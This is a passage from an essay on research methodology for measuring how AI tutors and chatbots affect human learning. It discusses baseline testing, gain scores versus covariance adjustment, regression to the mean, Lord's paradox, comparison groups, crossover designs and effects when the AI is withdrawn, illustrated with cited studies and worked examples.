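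The errors from unequal test difficulty cancel only if each group has as many students who took P first as took Q first. Among the students with human tutors in verbal reasoning, 57 took P first and only 22 took Q first. If Q were 5 points easier than P, their average gain would be about 2.2 points too high. Northcutt and colleagues therefore also adjusted for test order when they compared human and AI tutors.

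Researchers can go further by calibrating the questions. They first try the questions on many people and use a model such as Rasch's to place them all on a single scale of difficulty. They can then estimate a person's ability from any selection of those questions, so the two tests need not be equally hard. In the example above, both people would show a gain of 1 on the ability scale. Calibration can't fix a test that is far too easy, though, because a rise from 95% to 98% may depend on a single question.

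### When participants already use AI

Many participants in these experiments have used chatbots for years, so the baseline test no longer shows what they could do before AI. Of the 24 people in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), 23 had already used generative AI for writing, and weekly use ranged from 0 to 40 hours. The sample is too small to show how common prior use is, but it shows how widely prior use can vary between participants.

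When participants have already used AI a good deal before the first test, random assignment still makes the groups comparable, but the experiment measures the effect of *more* AI use. This is a bigger problem for measuring deskilling, because if someone's writing has already deteriorated through years of relying on a chatbot, the baseline records the deteriorated level. A study that finds no further decline would then seem to show that AI does no harm.

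Comparison groups now include regular AI users, for whom a few weeks without AI is a break from a habit. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), a small pilot study of undergraduates, found that writing confidence among students without AI varied substantially with their usual AI habits. It suggests measuring people's reliance on AI at the start and grouping them by it.

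Researchers can still get a clean starting point by teaching something new. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) recruited 318 university students who had the necessary background but had never studied the subject being taught, either game theory or Python programming. A student who uses a chatbot every day but has never studied game theory still starts as a beginner. But years of AI use may have changed how she studies, and the test will not reveal that.

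Researchers can also repeat the baseline test. In Rani and colleagues' *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news items without help at the start of each of three sessions over four weeks. Their unassisted accuracy was 6.8 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first, with a 95% interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 higher. The experiment had no comparison group, and only 67 of the 105 recruits completed it, so it suggests a possible decline but provides little evidence about the cause.

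Researchers can also ask people how much AI they use and adjust for it, which takes almost no effort. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, repeated its analyses with participants' own reports of how often they used AI. Only 4 of 71 estimates crossed a threshold of significance, and none of the differences between experimental conditions crossed the 5% threshold. However, the study measured outcomes such as closeness to the chatbot and over-reliance on it, not learning, and a single question about frequency gives little information about what people used the AI for.

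### Gain scores and covariance adjustment

Once researchers have two unassisted scores for each person, they can compare the groups in three ways. They can ignore the baseline and compare the later scores. They can subtract each person's baseline score from the later one and compare these *gain scores*. Or they can use *analysis of covariance* (ANCOVA), which estimates from the data how far a higher baseline score predicts a higher later score, and corrects for that much and no more. With the letters from the earlier example, where A is the AI group's average, C is the comparison group's, and 1 and 3 mean before and after, the three estimates are:

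later scores alone: A₃ − C₃

gain scores: (A₃ − C₃) − (A₁ − C₁)

covariance adjustment: (A₃ − C₃) − b × (A₁ − C₁)

The slope b is how many points apart two people in the same group tend to score on the later test when their baseline scores differ by one point. Ignoring the baseline treats b as 0, and using gain scores treats it as 1. The true slope is usually somewhere in between, because a person's first score reflects both lasting knowledge and luck on the day. When the scores on both tests are equally spread out, b equals r, the correlation between the two tests.

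All three methods are fair on average if researchers assign people at random. They differ in how much random noise they leave in the answer. If scores on each test have a variance (the square of the SD) of 1, the variance of a gain score is:

1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r)

Covariance adjustment removes the part of the later scores that the baseline predicts, which is r², and leaves 1 − r². Relative to later scores alone, the remaining variance is:

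| Correlation between tests | Later scores alone | Gain scores | Covariance adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| r = 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The number of participants an experiment needs is proportional to these variances. If comparing later scores alone would take 100 people, gain scores would take 120 at r = 0.4 and 80 at r = 0.6, while covariance adjustment would take 84 and 64. Below a correlation of 0.5, gain scores are worse than ignoring the baseline, because subtracting it adds more variance than it removes. The variance is always lower with covariance adjustment than with gain scores, by (1 − r)².

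Senn, König and Posch (2026), in *Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance*, note that these formulas hold exactly only for large samples. In smaller ones, covariance adjustment loses a little from having to estimate the slope, and it loses some precision if the groups happen to start at different levels. The loss from estimating the slope is under 1% with 20 participants, but if the baseline predicts almost nothing, there is little gain to offset even that. This seems to have happened in *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (2026), where scores on the first test did not predict the later outcomes at all. Gain scores would have been much worse there, with close to twice the variance of the later scores alone.

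The correlation between scores on the two tests also tends to fall as the time between them grows, according to *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means*. Gain scores therefore work worst for tests given months after the AI exposure, which are the most informative about lasting learning.

In the GRE experiment, the choice of method affected the conclusions. Students taught by Gemma 4 31B, the cheapest AI tutor, gained 12.7 points on average, 2.9 fewer than students with human tutors, who gained 15.6. After Northcutt and colleagues adjusted for starting scores and the order of the tests, the difference was 1.1 points, and the AI met their criterion for equivalence to a human tutor, which allowed a margin of about 4 points. For all the AI tutors together, they could not establish equivalence in either subject from gains alone, but with the adjustment they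 could in mathematics.

The low starting scores of the students with human tutors help explain this. In mathematics, the spread of the gains suggests that the two tests correlated at about 0.7. These students started 5 points behind the AI group, and with the same teaching they would probably have finished about 3.5 points behind. Gain scores count the other 1.5 points or so as an effect of the human tutors.

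Converting a result into SDs also requires choosing which SD to divide by. In mathematics, AI tutoring raised scores by 6.9 points more than no tutoring. Dividing by the SD of the gains, about 16.6 points, gives an effect of 0.41 SD, while dividing by the SD of the baseline scores, about 21 points, gives 0.33 SD. Both methods are valid, but their results are not comparable across studies.

### Regression to the mean

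The 1.5 points in the GRE example are a case of *regression to the mean*. People who do unusually badly on a test are partly less able and partly unlucky, and the bad luck usually doesn't repeat. On a second test they score closer to the average even if they have learned nothing.

If a group scores 1 SD below average on the first test and the correlation between the tests is 0.6, its expected score on the second test is 0.6 SD below average. The group appears to have gained 0.4 SD, but regression to the mean alone would produce that change. In many education studies, a gain of that size would count as a success.

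Scores can drift towards the average whenever somebody picks people for AI help because they scored badly. A school might give an AI tutor to the students who failed a maths test, or a company might give an assistant to its weakest employees, as in an example from *Principles and Guidelines*. Both will probably see improvement, but some of it would have happened without the AI. Choosing a comparison group in the same way solves this problem, because that group's scores will drift by the same amount.

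Regression to the mean also distorts estimates of who benefits most. Gain is the later score minus the baseline, so low scorers can appear to gain more even if the treatment didn't help them catch up. Researchers sometimes mistake this pattern for a treatment effect when they plot gain against baseline. *Most evidence for the compensation account of cognitive training is unreliable* shows that if two tests have equal spread and are uncorrelated, the baseline and the gain still correlate at −0.71. A better method is to compare people with and without the AI who started at the same level, as Northcutt and colleagues did with their four bands.

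Some education researchers instead use the *normalised gain*, which is the gain divided by the largest gain the person could have made. A student who goes from 50 to 75 out of 100 and one who goes from 90 to 95 both have a normalised gain of 0.5. The division was meant to remove the link between gain and starting score, but *Normal gains* (2026) shows that measurement errors in the first test can bring it back.

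### The dispute over gain scores

Psychologists have distrusted gain scores for decades, mainly because they considered them unreliable. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between people, with the rest coming from luck and other errors. If the two tests are equally spread out, the reliability of the gain is:

reliability of gain = (R₁ + R₃ − 2r) / (2 − 2r)

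R₁ and R₃ are the reliabilities of the baseline and the later test, and r is again the correlation between them. With reliabilities of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.7, which would be respectable for most tests, the reliability of the gain scores is (0.8 + 0.8 − 1.4) / (2 − 1.4), or about 0.33. About two-thirds of the variation in people's gains would then be noise, because subtracting one score from the other removes most of the stable ability that both tests measure but keeps the errors of both.

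*The reliability paradox* quotes Lee Cronbach and Lita Furby, who wrote in 1970 that researchers with questions about gains would usually be "better advised to frame their questions in other ways".

Williams and Zimmerman replied in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (1996) that the textbook calculation assumes the least favourable case, in which scores are equally spread out before and after. This is often untrue of learning, because beginners tend to start with similar low scores and move apart as some learn faster than others. If the reliabilities stay at 0.8 and the correlation at 0.7, but the SD is twice as large on the later test, the reliability of the gains rises from 0.33 to about 0.55.

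Gain scores can also be useful for comparing groups even when their reliability is low. Suppose an AI tutor raised every student's ability by exactly 10 points. Students' true gains would not differ, so the reliability of the gains would be zero, yet the average gain would still be a good estimate of the tutor's effect. *Beyond classical metrics* (2026) makes this point about difference scores in general. Dimitrov and Rumrill accept unreliable gains for testing whether a group improved on average, but not for correlating with another variable. If a researcher used such gains to test whether students who sent the AI more messages gained more, the differences between students' gains would be mostly noise.

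Gain scores are also easy to understand, and they show whether people improved or got worse relative to their own earlier level, which researchers need to know when studying deskilling. Covariance adjustment alone doesn't show this, because it only estimates the difference between groups. Dimitrov and Rumrill add that when the slope b is exactly 1, gain scores are slightly more powerful than covariance adjustment, because they don't require estimating the slope. But that is rare, and *Does Exercise Improve Cognitive Performance?* (2016) reports that methodologists generally prefer covariance adjustment in randomised experiments. It makes sense to use covariance adjustment to estimate the learning effect and to report the average gains next to it.

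### Lord's paradox

When people decide for themselves whether to use AI, comparing changes in scores and adjusting for starting scores can give contradictory results, and adding participants won't resolve the contradiction. Frederic Lord, a statistician at the Educational Testing Service, described the problem in 1967 with an invented example, which *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) retells. A school weighs its boys and girls at the start and end of the year. Some children gain weight and some lose it, but the average for each sex stays the same. One statistician compares the changes and finds no difference between boys and girls. Another adjusts for starting weight and finds that boys gained more.

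Now suppose that some students at a university choose to use an AI tutor for a term, and that they were doing better than the others to begin with. They average 60 on an unassisted test at the start and 60 at the end. The students who don't use it average 40 both times. By gain scores, the AI had no effect. With a slope of 0.6, covariance adjustment gives:

(60 − 40) − 0.6 × (60 − 40) = 8

The AI seems to have raised scores by 8 points. If the weaker students had chosen the AI instead, and again nobody's average had changed, the same calculation would make the AI seem to have lowered scores by 8 points.

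Covariance adjustment compares AI users and non-users who had the same starting score. Suppose two students both scored 50 at the start. The AI user scored below her group's average, so her next score will tend to rise towards it, to about 54. The non-user scored above his group's average, so his next score will tend to fall towards it, to about 46. The 8-point gap comes from regression to the mean, because the two groups have different means.

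Which statistician is right depends on what would have happened without the AI, and the scores can't show that. If the users were better students who would have stayed 20 points ahead anyway, the AI had no effect and gain scores give the correct answer. If their lead was partly temporary, perhaps because students tended to try the tutor after a good week, and would have shrunk to 12 points without the AI, then the AI added the other 8.

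*Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* (2014) includes a simulation of the first case, with test scores for 105 imaginary children in two groups. The groups differed in ability, but no child's ability changed, so scores moved only because of random error. Score changes did not differ systematically between the groups until the researchers adjusted for the first score. A more reliable baseline test would shrink this false effect. Dimitrov and Rumrill warn that errors in the baseline can seriously bias covariance adjustment when people are not randomly assigned to groups.

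*Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* (2021), by contrast, argues that gain scores cannot give causal effects unless researchers assign the treatment at random. Gain scores give the right answer in the simulation only because its designers kept ability constant. Researchers working with real data have to make a similar assumption, which two tests can't confirm.

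Researchers are also divided in practice. *Target parameters and bias in non-causal change-score analyses with measurement errors* (2023) cites a review of studies of change in leading psychology journals, in which 77% had adjusted for the baseline score and 23% had not. Researchers studying people who chose to use AI should report both analyses, because a reader who sees only one can't tell whether the other would have given the opposite result. Scores from several terms before anyone used the AI would help more. If the future users had been 20 points ahead every time, it would be hard to argue that their lead was temporary.

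## What the AI group is compared with

The comparison group has to do something during the exposure phase, and the learning effect is the AI's effect relative to that activity. As in Trattner's example, the same AI can look like a good teacher or a useless one depending on the activity it is compared with.

### One writing tool, five comparison groups

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, compared one AI writing tool with five alternatives in three experiments with about 7,200 people recruited online. Everyone rewrote a bad cover letter as a baseline test and took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing. The researchers then randomly assigned people to different kinds of practice or to none. The AI tool instantly rewrote any text people gave it to follow the five principles. After the practice stage, everyone rewrote a different letter without AI, and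 GPT-4o scored the result on the same principles.

| What the comparison group did after the lesson | Learning effect of practising with the AI |
|---|---|
| No practice | +0.47 SD |
| Practised alone | +0.38 SD (+0.34 SD when repeated) |
| Practised with Google Search | +0.46 SD |
| Practised with feedback from professional editors | +0.20 SD |
| Read a letter that the AI had rewritten | No detectable difference |

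People who practised alone wrote no better a day later than people who had not practised at all (a difference of 0.05 SD). A four-minute exercise may be too short to teach much, so doing better than this group is a modest achievement.

The last row matters most for explaining the result. People in this group read an AI-written version of the practice letter but could not edit it. They learned as much as people practising with the tool and spent over two minutes less on the task. The benefit therefore seems to have come from seeing a good example, which a teacher could have printed and handed out. If the people practising alone had received one, the study might have found no learning benefit from the tool.

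The AI group's lead over the editors' group is less secure than it looks. The 49 editors had an average of 25 years' experience, and they gave each participant in their group written comments and a rewritten letter. GPT-4o's scores favoured the AI group, but those scores were based on the principles that the tool was built to apply. When other people judged which of two letters was more likely to win an interview, letters from the AI and editor groups each won 51% of the time, and letters from the Google group won 47%.

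### Textbooks, search engines and classes

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an extract from an economics textbook. One group had only the text. A second group also had an AI tutor throughout, and a third had to read for 10 minutes before the tutor appeared. All the students had already taken a baseline test on a different extract, and none had the text or the tutor in the final test.

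Students with either form of the tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than students with only the text. The gain was 0.34 SD with unrestricted access and 0.13 SD with delayed access, and the latter was not significant. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than those with delayed access, though this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.066). The researchers had predicted that making students read first would work better. Students with unrestricted access still read for almost six minutes on average before asking the tutor anything.

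The textbook group read a seven-page extract and could not take notes, highlight, open a website or leave early. Outside a laboratory, a student who had finished reading would probably try some exercises or write a summary. The experiment therefore shows that the tutor is more effective than 25 minutes of reading, but not that it is more effective than studying.

A comparison group with a search engine has more help than one with no tools. The working paper *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?* (Li, Liu and Ye, 2026) reports an experiment with 583 students in 12 analytics courses. According to *The Answer Machine*, a review of the paper, students with standard ChatGPT scored 7.14 points higher in practice than students with a search engine, but 4.18 points lower on a pen-and-paper exam. A third group used the same model with an instruction of about 200 words to break problems down,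 explain the background and withhold the final answer. This group scored 9.23 points higher than the search group on the exam.

Lira and colleagues also compared AI with a search engine, and the AI group did much better. The tasks probably explain the difference. People can see the short sentences and formatting in a good cover letter and copy them next time, but the answer to a statistics problem doesn't show how to reach it. Lira and colleagues doubt that their result would carry over to mathematics or programming.

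*Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) tested several of these alternatives in one experiment with about 120 people. On the second of three tasks, the ChatGPT group averaged 67.9, about 20 points above the control group, 7 above a group with an electronic textbook and 1 above a group with Google. The size of ChatGPT's advantage therefore depends on the comparison group. On the third task, the control group had the highest average, 46.0, and the ChatGPT group the lowest, 41.2, but the differences between the groups were not significant.

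Search engines are no longer free of AI, because Google now answers many queries with AI-written summaries. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) switched these summaries off for its comparison group and blocked the main chatbot sites. This keeps the two conditions distinct, but students don't normally search that way. Working without any AI is also unusual for many students. At Middlebury College, where Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment, more than 80% of students already used it.

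A good class is much harder to beat than a textbook. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared a purpose-built AI tutor with Harvard physics classes in which students spent their time on activities and discussion, a method that usually teaches more than lectures do. Miller told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the course was already "very, very well taught". Students learned more with the tutor, and in less time. But the two conditions differed in so many ways, including the pace and the presence of classmates and an instructor, that the result can't show which differences mattered.

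At the other extreme, the comparison group gets no extra teaching. In a Nigerian trial by De Simone and colleagues, secondary-school students attended after-school English sessions with a teacher and Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, and later scored 0.24 SD higher in English than students outside the programme. That effect includes the extra hours and the teacher, so a school can use it to decide whether to run the programme, but not to tell whether the chatbot added anything.

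Differences between comparison groups make averages across studies harder to interpret. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* pools 14 randomised trials with unassisted tests and finds an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.29. It includes only trials with a "clean no-AI control". But the groups without AI had different alternatives, including bedside teaching in a hospital (where the AI group did 0.07 SD worse), the usual mathematics lessons (0.26 SD better) and ordinary internet resources (0.40 SD better). The average doesn't describe the effect of replacing any one of these with AI.

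### What to hold equal

An AI tutor may give students more feedback, show them complete solutions, and change how many problems they try and how long they work. If the comparison group differs on all of these, a researcher can tell that the tutor helped, but not which differences were responsible.

In the mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, the guided tutor was built with solutions and common mistakes that the control group did not have, so the effect of the chatbot can't be separated from the effect of that material. A comparison group given the same solutions and hints on paper would have shown what the chatbot itself contributed.

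*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) used a comparison group of roughly that kind. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools, who did their mathematics on Eedi, an online learning platform. When they got the first question of a unit wrong, 91 pupils saw a hint that experts had written in advance for that mistake. The other 74 chatted instead with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, whose messages a human tutor checked before sending.

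| Pupils who then answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | AI with human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Pupils answered the first question of the next unit without help. On that question, pupils who had used supervised AI did 10 points better than those who had been given the hints, but only 5.5 points better than those who had a human tutor. The 95% interval for the comparison with human tutors ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The large gaps on the repeated question are a poor guide to learning, because the tutored pupils had just discussed that question with a tutor before answering it again.

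The most precise comparison uses the same software with one feature changed. In a school physics study, two groups used a tutoring program called Rimac for one class period. The program broke every step into smaller ones for one group, but for the other it did so only where a pupil's earlier answers suggested a need. Nearly everything except this adaptation to the pupil was the same. According to *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education*, only one of four studies that compared an adaptive program with a simpler one found a significant difference. Adaptation may add less than people assume, or the studies may have been too small to detect its effect (the Rimac study had 72 pupils).

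Groups given the same amount of practice time may not answer the same number of questions. In an experiment by Franco and colleagues, 572 students at the University of Nottingham had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and then about 20 minutes for practice questions. Students with ChatGPT attempted fewer questions, perhaps because reading its replies took a while, and did no better or worse on the exam than students without it. If the researchers had fixed the number of questions instead, the AI group would have needed more time. They could not fix both, so they would have had to decide which mattered more.

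### When equal time changes the answer

Giving both groups the same time measures only how much students learn in that time. Contractor and Reyes separate this from how much time students choose to spend, which AI can reduce even as it increases how much they learn in a given time.

Suppose that students learn 0.6 points a minute with an AI and 0.5 without it. If everyone must study for 25 minutes, the AI group learns 15 points and the others 12.5. Left to themselves, students with the AI might finish in 20 minutes and the others in 30:

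AI group: 20 × 0.6 = 12 points

comparison group: 30 × 0.5 = 15 points

The AI group scores 2.5 points higher than the comparison group in one experiment and 3 points lower in the other, although the same AI teaches equally well in both. The fixed-time experiment shows how much the AI could help students who keep working, and the other shows what is likely to happen when a teacher sets homework.

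Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates the same time limit, 35 minutes, to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool, and the others had Google, Wikipedia and the college library. The AI group scored 0.28 SD higher on an unassisted test straight afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later, though the later difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.068). Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, but the AI group wrote less and read more. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean AI will raise learning in general, because students in the laboratory had little reason to finish early, whereas in ordinary coursework many probably use AI to save time.

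Evidence from homework suggests that making everyone work for the same time could hide harm from AI use. According to Contractor and Reyes, a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues found that students who used AI scored lower on the exam, and that the loss was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students scored as well on the exam.

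Students chose how long to spend, so those who used AI and still took their time may have been unusually conscientious. Their results therefore don't show that AI is harmless as long as people don't rush. Adjusting statistically for minutes worked has the same problem. Unlike a baseline score, time spent is determined during the exposure and is one of the ways AI affects learning, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect and leaves a comparison between different sorts of student.

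A tool can also help students by getting them to spend more time on their work. In the experiment by Li, Liu and Ye, students with the guided chatbot spent about half a minute longer on each problem than students with standard ChatGPT. Longer practice went with higher exam scores among the guided students but not among the others. Giving both groups the same time limit might have removed some of the guided version's benefit.

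Researchers with enough participants can randomly assign people either to work for a fixed time or to stop when they like. Those with fewer should choose one approach based on whether they want to know what an AI can teach or how it will affect students' study habits. Either way, they should record how long everyone worked.

### Giving each person both conditions

In a *crossover design*, every person goes through both conditions, half in one order and half in the other. Each person is compared with themselves, so differences between people largely cancel out and the experiment can detect an effect with far fewer participants.

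Comparing the same people with and without AI works well for measuring assisted performance. *Experimenting with Generative AI* (2024) had 121 economics students in Thailand do writing and data-analysis tasks with and without ChatGPT. It used two sets of tasks of equal difficulty and split the students into four groups, to balance which set they did with ChatGPT and whether they had it first or second. One outcome was how well they did with ChatGPT. The comparison works for this outcome because using ChatGPT on one task doesn't much change how well a student does another task without it an hour later.

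Learning causes the same problem here as in the reversal design, because people take what they learn in the first period into the second. Medical researchers call this *carryover*, and in drug trials they often leave a long enough gap between periods for the first drug to leave the body. In a learning study, a gap long enough to remove carryover would remove the learning that researchers want to measure.

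In an invented example, everyone starts at 50 on an unassisted test. A period of practising alone adds 10 points, a period of practising with AI adds 4, and nobody forgets anything. The learning effect of the AI, compared with practising alone, is therefore −6 points.

| | Start | After period 1 | After period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first, then alone | 50 | 54 | 64 |
| Alone first, then AI | 50 | 60 | 64 |

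After the first period, the people who have just used AI are 6 points behind. After the second, the people who have just used AI have 64 points and so does everyone else, a difference of 0. Averaging the two periods gives −3, half the true effect. In general:

crossover estimate = true effect − (carryover from AI − carryover from the alternative) / 2

Carryover here means the number of points that the first period adds to the score after the second. In the example it is 4 for the AI and 10 for practising alone, so the estimate is −6 − (4 − 10)/2 = −3. The bias would be zero if both conditions had the same carryover, but a learning effect is itself a difference in carryover. The longer the learning lasts, the more the design underestimates the effect.

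Researchers can fix this by testing people before each period and comparing gains, which in this example are 4 and 10 points in both periods. They then have to assume that the first period doesn't affect how people learn in the second. That is doubtful if someone who has learned to rely on a chatbot puts in less effort without it. A test a month later wouldn't help, because by then everyone has had both conditions and both groups have 64 points.

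Teaching a different topic in each period reduces the problem. Kestin and colleagues did this with 194 students over two consecutive weeks, teaching surface tension in one and fluid flow in the other. Each group had the AI tutor for one topic and the class for the other. Knowing about surface tension helps little with fluid flow, so the physics learned in the first week should have had little effect on the second week's scores. Study habits and practice with the tutor could still carry over. The design measures the effect of a single lesson, so it can't show what a term of AI tutoring would do.

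A comparison in which each student appears twice also needs an analysis that allows for this. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning: a re-analysis* (2026) highlights the original paper's claim that the median gain with the tutor was "over double" the gain in class, measured from a baseline of 2.75 points across 316 scores. Those scores came from fewer than 200 students. Two scores from one student tend to be similar, so they carry less information than scores from two different students.

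The Eedi trial switched pupils between conditions much more often. Each time one of the 74 pupils in the tutoring group needed help, the trial randomly assigned either a human or the supervised AI to give it. According to the report on the trial, this let the researchers compare the two on the same pupils, and so get a useful result from five schools, but the design could not isolate the cumulative effect of working with the AI. A pupil who had an AI session on Monday and a human one on Tuesday brought whatever she had learned on Monday to Tuesday's questions, and after seven weeks no group of pupils had worked only with the AI or only with a human.

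The tutors also learned from the AI sessions. They spent part of the day supervising the AI and part teaching on their own, and three of the five whom the researchers interviewed had picked up teaching ideas from the AI's messages. One had begun asking pupils what made them think an answer was right, instead of trying to identify the misconception herself. If tutors used such ideas in their own sessions, those sessions improved, and the trial understated the difference between human and AI tutoring. The report recommends giving each pupil one kind of support throughout a longer study.

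Another solution is to switch whole classes between conditions instead of individual students. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned university classes either to start using AI tools designed by their own instructors or to wait one term. Because each term brings new students, nobody learns the same course under both conditions. The trial covered 7,200 students, and AI raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 SD (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). The comparison classes carried on as usual, so part of the gain may have come from instructors rethinking their courses, with technical support from the researchers. A group of instructors who redesigned their courses without AI would have shown how much of the gain came from the redesign.

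### A swap at the end

Some experiments keep people in one condition for several sessions and swap them only at the end. The best-known is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in which 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Only 18 people took part in the fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided were given it.

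The study introduced the term "cognitive debt", and later papers often cite its fourth session as evidence that the harm persists. *PAUSE* (2026), for example, reports "lingering effects" when ChatGPT users later wrote unaided, and *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that they remained less engaged. In a commentary, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue that the results should be read more conservatively.

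Even with more people, the swap would have left a gap. There are four combinations of what people did before and what they have now:

| | Last session without AI | Last session with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier sessions with AI** | P | Q |
| **Earlier sessions without AI** | R | S |

The learning effect is P − R, and the availability effect for people who are used to the AI is Q − P. The swap produced only P and S, and the difference between them mixes the effect of past AI use with the effect of having the AI now. Researchers therefore have to compare the former ChatGPT users' unaided session with other people's unaided sessions from earlier in the experiment. By the fourth session, those other people had also practised unaided writing three times, while the ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time. The ChatGPT users' lower engagement could reflect that unfamiliarity, and brain activity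 is not a test of how well someone writes.

Switching a randomly chosen half of each group to the other condition, while the rest continue as before, would fix this by filling all four cells. With 18 people, each cell would have had only four or five, far too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

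## The test after the AI is withdrawn

When researchers take the AI away and test everyone, the AI group's scores depend on both what its members can do alone and how they react to losing a tool they were using a minute earlier. The comparison group loses nothing. If the AI group does worse, its members may have learned less, or they may be confused, annoyed or no longer trying. Schools have good reason to avoid a tool if it reduces learning, but little reason if students are only flustered for a few minutes after losing it.

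### Other reasons for a low score

Part of the gap may come from disruption. Someone who has spent twenty minutes typing questions into a panel beside each problem gets used to working that way and has to adjust when the panel disappears. Researchers can give the comparison group a panel too, perhaps with general tips, and remove it at the same time. They can also start the test with a few unscored warm-up items.

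A longer test helps as well, because disruption should fade while missing knowledge should not. This invented example gives the share of problems that people solve in successive parts of a test:

| | Items 1–3 | Items 4–6 | Items 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| AI group, if its only problem is disruption | 50% | 64% | 70% |
| AI group, if it learned less | 58% | 58% | 58% |

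If the test stopped after three items, disruption would produce a gap of 20 points and weaker learning a gap of 12, so harmless disruption would look like the more serious problem. Recovery during a long test doesn't prove that the gap came from disruption, because each item gives people some practice and those who learned less may also catch up. A gap that closes within the first few items is more likely to come from disruption.

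A test can also have several rounds. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game with an AI's help and then played two rounds without it. With the AI, they finished with 27.3 of the 64 squares on average, compared with 21.5 for people who never had its help. They had no reliable advantage in the unassisted rounds. A second round lets researchers check whether a poor result in the first was only a temporary reaction.

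People are also more tired by the time they take the last test. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), which estimates how well people solve problems alone and with an AI, everyone worked alone first. In data where AI use was not tied to the second phase, scores were slightly lower in that phase, probably because of tiredness. When the unassisted test comes last, tiredness lowers both groups' scores. It may lower the comparison group's scores more, because its members have been working without help, and that would hide part of any learning shortfall in the AI group.

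Low effort is harder to rule out. Many of these experiments pay online participants a flat fee, so participants earn the same if they guess. *Effects of experimental situation on group cooperation and individual performance* found that online workers on fixed pay did worse on a dull anagram task than online workers with a financial incentive. Among the other participants, those on fixed pay did not do worse.

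People who have just used an AI may also stop trying because working alone feels worse by contrast. *Creating a model of cross-task motivation*, a review of research on how one task affects the next, describes a study by Shin and Grant in which a very interesting task made the next one feel dull, and people did worse on it. Moderate interest in the first task carried over to the next. Liu and colleagues suggest that once a chatbot has finished several tasks in seconds, people expect tasks to be quick, so doing one by hand feels like more work than before.

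The usual remedy is to pay for correct answers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which everyone, with or without earlier access to an AI, answered paid questions about their task after the AI was withdrawn. The Berlin tutoring experiment by Fischer and colleagues also rewarded correct answers on its final exam, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. Money can also change how people use the AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and gave more correct answers. Researchers who want payment to affect only the final test should therefore not announce the payment until practice is over.

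Researchers can measure how much of a gap comes from low effort by paying randomly chosen people in each group for correct answers. Suppose the AI group scores 12 points below the comparison group among people who aren't paid, and 4 points below among people who are. Then 8 of the 12 points came from low effort. Like the Solomon design, this compares two differences, so it needs a large sample.

Researchers disagree about whether lower effort is a flaw in the test or one of its findings. If AI makes people give up sooner on hard problems, that is a real effect and may be an important one, since people who give up don't practise. But giving up sooner is different from being unable to solve the problems, and measuring it requires a test in which giving up has consequences.

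Researchers also have to decide whether to warn people that a test is coming. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, asked people to copy layouts of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet into another, when only one window was visible at a time. People could look back as often as they liked, which is a form of *cognitive offloading*, or using something external to save mental effort. The researchers ran three experiments with 172 people in each:

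- In the first, half the participants had to wait two seconds whenever they reopened the original. They looked back less and did worse at copying, but remembered the layouts better in a surprise test.
- In the second, people knew about the test, and offloading still harmed their memory.
- In the third, some people had to offload as much as possible but knew that a test was coming. They almost completely made up for the loss.

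A surprise test measures what people learn without trying, while an announced test measures what they can learn when they try. Students usually know there will be an exam, but an employee using an AI to write reports doesn't expect to lose access to it.

### Three experiments on giving up

Liu and colleagues ran experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In each experiment, the AI group worked through a series of problems with a chatbot, then three more without it. The control group had no AI at any point. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right. These figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper.

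| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Fractions | Fractions | Reading comprehension |
| People recruited | 354 | 667 | 201 |
| Baseline test | None | 3 problems | 1 question |
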